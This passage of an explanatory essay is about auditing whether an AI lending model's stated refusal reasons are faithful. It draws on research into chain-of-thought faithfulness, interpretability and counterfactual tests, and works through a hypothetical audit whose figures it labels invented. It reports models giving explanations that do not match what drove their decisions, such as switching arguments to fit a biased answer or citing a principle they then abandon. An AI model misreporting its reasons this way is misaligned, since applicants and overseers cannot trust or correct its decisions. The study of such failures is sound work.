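Another family of tests changes the trace itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's traces short, reworded them and put mistakes into them, and found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied a lot between tasks. If the answer changes when the trace does, the trace affects the answer, but since meaningless tokens can also help a model, it may not do so through the reasoning it seems to describe.

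*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* addresses the narrower question of whether a trace that ends in the right answer is a valid derivation of it. The researchers trained small models on synthetic school mathematics problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees and the number of organs in each. In its trace, a model assigns each quantity a letter, defines the letter, and calculates the quantity from earlier ones. A program then checks that every letter is defined, that the arithmetic is right, and that each step uses the quantities the problem specifies.

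The researchers trained the main model only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Of those, traces that look right until compared with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
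| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

In nearly all the cases in the last column, a step used the wrong quantity, but the final answer can still be right when this happens. In the salt marsh problem, there are 21 manatees and each has 21 salivary glands, so a model that adds the number of manatees when it should have added the number of glands per manatee still gets the right total.

When a correct answer follows an invalid trace, the trace doesn't prove the answer, but it may still be faithful. The researchers say they didn't measure faithfulness. The model may have added the manatees and reached the correct answer by luck, in which case the trace reported its calculation accurately. Or it may have added the glands and written the wrong letter.

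An auditor therefore can't infer from a good decision that the stated reason for it is true. She also can't check the letters the way the program checked the traces, because each trace defined the letters it used, but nobody has defined "unstable".

### Looking inside the model

Looking inside the model might seem to avoid the problem of interpreting its words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse auto-encoders to compare the features active in a model when it answers a question directly with those active when it answers after writing a trace. They then removed the features that the two had in common and measured the effect on the direct answer:

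- Δ*p* = (probability of the answer) − (probability of the answer with the shared features removed)

Removing the shared features typically made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other active features at random had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some features that mattered also didn't appear in what the trace said.

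An auditor who used this method on the lender's model would still need to know what the features represent. Suppose she finds a feature labelled "unstable income" and shows that removing it reverses the refusals. Someone chose that label by looking at the files that activate the feature. If nearly all those files show both varying earnings and a new job, she can't tell from the label which of the two the feature responds to.

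### Predicting other decisions

If a stated reason is true, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea, using data on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. A model decided a case and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision on a case that differed in one or two respects, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

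- gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain would be 25%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found gains of 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same decisions. Like the Macbeth experiment, this suggests that stated reasons carry information.

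But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to say whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that change only one factor because they miss cases where factors work together. The criticism is fair, since a model might refuse people with varying incomes only if they also have large debts. However, scores on their own test depend on how predictors understand the explanation. If an explanation truthfully uses "unstable" to mean varying earnings, a predictor who takes it to mean having a new job will make bad predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026)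 also found that the measured benefit of explanations depends on how researchers construct the new cases.

### A hundred refusals

A worked example shows how much the interpretation can matter. All its figures are invented. Suppose the lender's model has refused 100 applicants with the line "Declined because income is unstable", and the auditor has narrowed the meaning of "unstable" down to two candidates:

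- (A) the applicant's monthly income varied by more than 25 per cent
- (B) the applicant recently changed employer.

These are more exact versions of "fluctuating" and "likely to stop", assuming that people are more likely to lose a new job. All 100 files show both A and B.

The auditor evens out the monthly amounts in each file without changing the yearly total, which removes A, and runs the model again. It now approves 72 applicants. She then restores the original amounts and replaces the new employer with a long-standing one, which removes B. This time it approves 9. So for the same model behaviour, the stated reason passes the test in 72 per cent of the files if "unstable" means A, and in 9 per cent if it means B.

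A reason can fail this test and still be true if the decision had two sufficient causes. If two people push open a door that either could have opened alone, both helped to open it, even though it would still have opened if only one of them had pushed. A model may likewise refuse any applicant who has a varying income or a new employer. If an applicant has both, removing just one doesn't change the decision.

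To look for such cases, the auditor removes A and B together from the files where neither change worked on its own. Suppose there are 19 such files and the model now approves 14, which means that either A or B alone was enough for a refusal in those 14. It still refuses the other 5. When she restores A and B in those 5 files and removes the applicants' debts instead, the model approves them, so the applicants' incomes didn't lead to the refusals.

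She should also rerun the original files several times, since some decisions might have changed by chance even if she hadn't edited anything.

### When a test fails

Suppose the auditor assumes that "unstable" means B, finds that the reason passes in only 9 files, and reports that the lender's letters are usually false. The lender can reply that the auditor has misunderstood the word. Her test checked two claims together, that "unstable" means B and that B led to the refusals. The poor result shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in the early twentieth century.

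In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked 15 models thousands of pairs of questions, each pair naming the same two items in opposite orders. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, Gemini often said no again, this time saying that "south of" can't be meaningfully applied to places on different continents.

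The researchers count this as unfaithful reasoning, in which the model switches arguments to support an answer it is already biased towards. But both answers are correct if "south of" applies only to places in the same region. There are good reasons to doubt that Gemini was using the phrase that way. It gave the second "no" in only 126 of 200 attempts, and its first answer compared hemispheres as if distance didn't matter.

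Ambiguity did affect the study's results. In earlier versions, the models' rates of unfaithfulness ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, but with a better filter for ambiguous questions, they ranged from 0.04% to 13.5%. The researchers also repeated the questions about north and south using places with almost the same longitude, where the meaning of "south of" is clearer, and their main findings still held. An auditor can likewise test a reason on files where its candidate meanings agree.

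The opposite mistake is to choose whichever meaning makes the model truthful. The principle of charity doesn't justify this, because the auditor is trying to find out whether the model is right about its reasons. If she picks A *because* that makes 72 letters true, the lender couldn't have done badly. The lender would do even better if "unstable" meant "A or B", since removing both would presumably reverse 95 of the 100 refusals. If the word meant "whatever led to the refusal", every letter would be true, but applicants would learn nothing from them.

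Having many candidates also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose each irrelevant factor has a 5% chance of passing the auditor's test, and she tries ten such factors as meanings for a word. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dividing their 5% threshold by the number of factors they tested. That protects against lucky passes, but an auditor could still favor the meaning that suits the lender.

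### Settling the meaning on separate files

The auditor can avoid both mistakes by settling the meaning on one set of files and testing the reason on another. With the first set, she checks when the model uses the word "unstable", not what reverses its decisions. To tell the candidate meanings apart, she needs some files that show A without B and others that show B without A.

She should include applicants whom the model approved and ask it to describe every applicant's income. The letters alone could mislead her, because the model writes them only when it refuses someone. If A leads to refusals and the model writes "unstable" in every refusal, whatever the reason, the word will still appear mostly in files that show A.

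Suppose (again with invented figures) that the model calls the income unstable in 93 of 100 files where only A applies and in 4 of 100 where only B applies. This counts strongly against B, and also against "A or B", which would apply to both sets. The auditor writes down that "unstable" means A and only then tests the reason on the hundred refusals, where it passes in 72. If the first results had favoured B, it would have passed in only 9, and she would have had to report that. Because the test could have gone against the lender, a good result is some evidence in the lender's favour.

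If the letter means what applicants would take it to mean, regardless of the model's habits, the first set should consist of uses by applicants and loan officers. The method is otherwise the same. It can also fail to settle the meaning. If the model calls half the incomes in each group unstable and the auditor can't find a reason, she still has more than one candidate meaning and shouldn't pick one just to get a result.

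When she tests the reason, she should give the model the same instructions the lender gives it, including any request for an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, notes that asking a model to explain its decision may influence the decision. If she leaves out that request, she may be testing a slightly different decision from the one in the letter.

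### Making reasons easier to check

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the lender had fixed the meaning in advance. It could give its model a list of permitted reasons and define each one. For example, it could define "variable income" as monthly income that varied by more than 25 per cent over the last twelve months. A program could then check the bank statements to see whether the definition applies. The auditor would only need to establish whether the variation led to the refusal, though she might also use plug-in evaluation to see whether the model treats the term and its definition alike.

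The model could also state its reason as a prediction: "If your monthly income had varied by less than 25 per cent, we would have approved your application." This wording replaces both "unstable" and the ambiguous "because". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test. A model makes the smallest edit to its input that it thinks will change its decision, and the researchers check whether the decision changes. Models aren't reliable at this yet. According to Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, a 2025 study found that models tend to change the input too much or too little.

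*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of training that might help. It would score models on how well their answers to different questions fit together, including how well a model's description of itself fits what it does. In the simplest version, a group of answers scores 0 if consistent and −1 if not, and training tries to raise the average. Pres and colleagues would combine this with ordinary training, because consistency is easy to achieve in useless ways. For example, a model that refused everyone and said so would be perfectly consistent. Training could also produce a match by changing the model's decisions to fit its descriptions, which would make its future letters more accurate but wouldn't help with the translator's letter.

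A more elaborate proposal is to have AI systems keep structured records of what they have committed to. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) describe a form with fields for each claim, its type, the evidence for it, the tests it has undergone and the verdict. The type of claim determines the test, so "Her new job led to the refusal" needs evidence of causation, not just statistical association. A system that follows the rules can't make a lasting change, such as saving to memory or approving a plan, without a record.

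Chang and Chang haven't yet tested whether these records improve decisions. They also say the scores measure compliance with TRACE's rules, so a record could score well and still contain a false reason.

The most serious objection to all such schemes is that a model may state a reason in the required form without following it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained some models on traces from unrelated problems. These models learned to write such traces before every answer, and they still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. Models that wrote no trace got 88% right, so the traces don't seem to have helped.

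A model may write tidy reasoning traces only because its training examples were tidy. On problems with 15 operations, models trained on traces without unnecessary steps left such steps out 99.9% of the time, while models trained on traces that calculated everything left them out only 40% of the time. Someone who saw only the tidy traces might mistake a style learned from examples for careful planning.

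The objection is right that a completed form isn't evidence that its contents are true, but the form can still help because a definite false entry is much easier to catch than a vague one. The auditor can also test whether the model's decision depends on the entries. If the model fills in the fields before it decides, she can change "variable income: yes" to "no" and see whether the decision changes.

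The lender could go further and let a program make the decision from the form. Lyu and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2023, where a model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer. Here, the model would copy the monthly amounts from the bank statements, and a program would refuse anyone whose income varied by more than 25 per cent. The stated reason would then be true of the program by design. The model might still copy an amount wrongly, but the auditor could catch that by checking the statements. However, this works only for decisions that a lender can write down as rules, and lenders presumably use language models partly because they can't do that for some decisions.

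### Which verdict to report

An auditor should choose among four verdicts on the causal reading of a letter, after listing the candidate meanings that she hasn't been able to exclude:

- **True**, if on every remaining candidate the reason describes the applicant correctly and what it names helped to produce the decision. The best evidence is that changing it in the applicant's own file reverses the decision while irrelevant changes don't.
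- **False**, if on every remaining candidate the reason misdescribes the applicant or names something that didn't help to produce the decision. A decision that stays the same after one change isn't enough, because another sufficient cause may have taken over.
- **Unknown**, if further evidence could settle the matter but she doesn't have it. This includes evidence of how the model uses the word.
- **Indeterminate**, if she has studied how the word is used, more than one candidate remains, and the candidates give different verdicts.

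The table below shows what the verdicts on the hundred refusals would be if the auditor had looked for other sufficient causes and found none.

| Files | What reverses the refusal | If "unstable" means A | If it means B | If nothing decides between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Removing A | True | False | Indeterminate |
| 9 | Removing B | False | True | Indeterminate |
| 14 | Removing both, but not either one alone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
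| 5 | Removing the debts | False | False | False |

The 14 files stay unknown because reversing the decision can't show whether the model used A, B or both, though evidence from inside the model might. If both contributed, the letters in those files are true on either meaning.

Each verdict applies to a single letter, and the overall rate can't replace it. If "unstable" means A and the lender can no longer rerun one applicant's file, the auditor can tell that applicant that the reason was true in at least 72 of 100 similar cases, but the verdict on the applicant's own letter is still "unknown".
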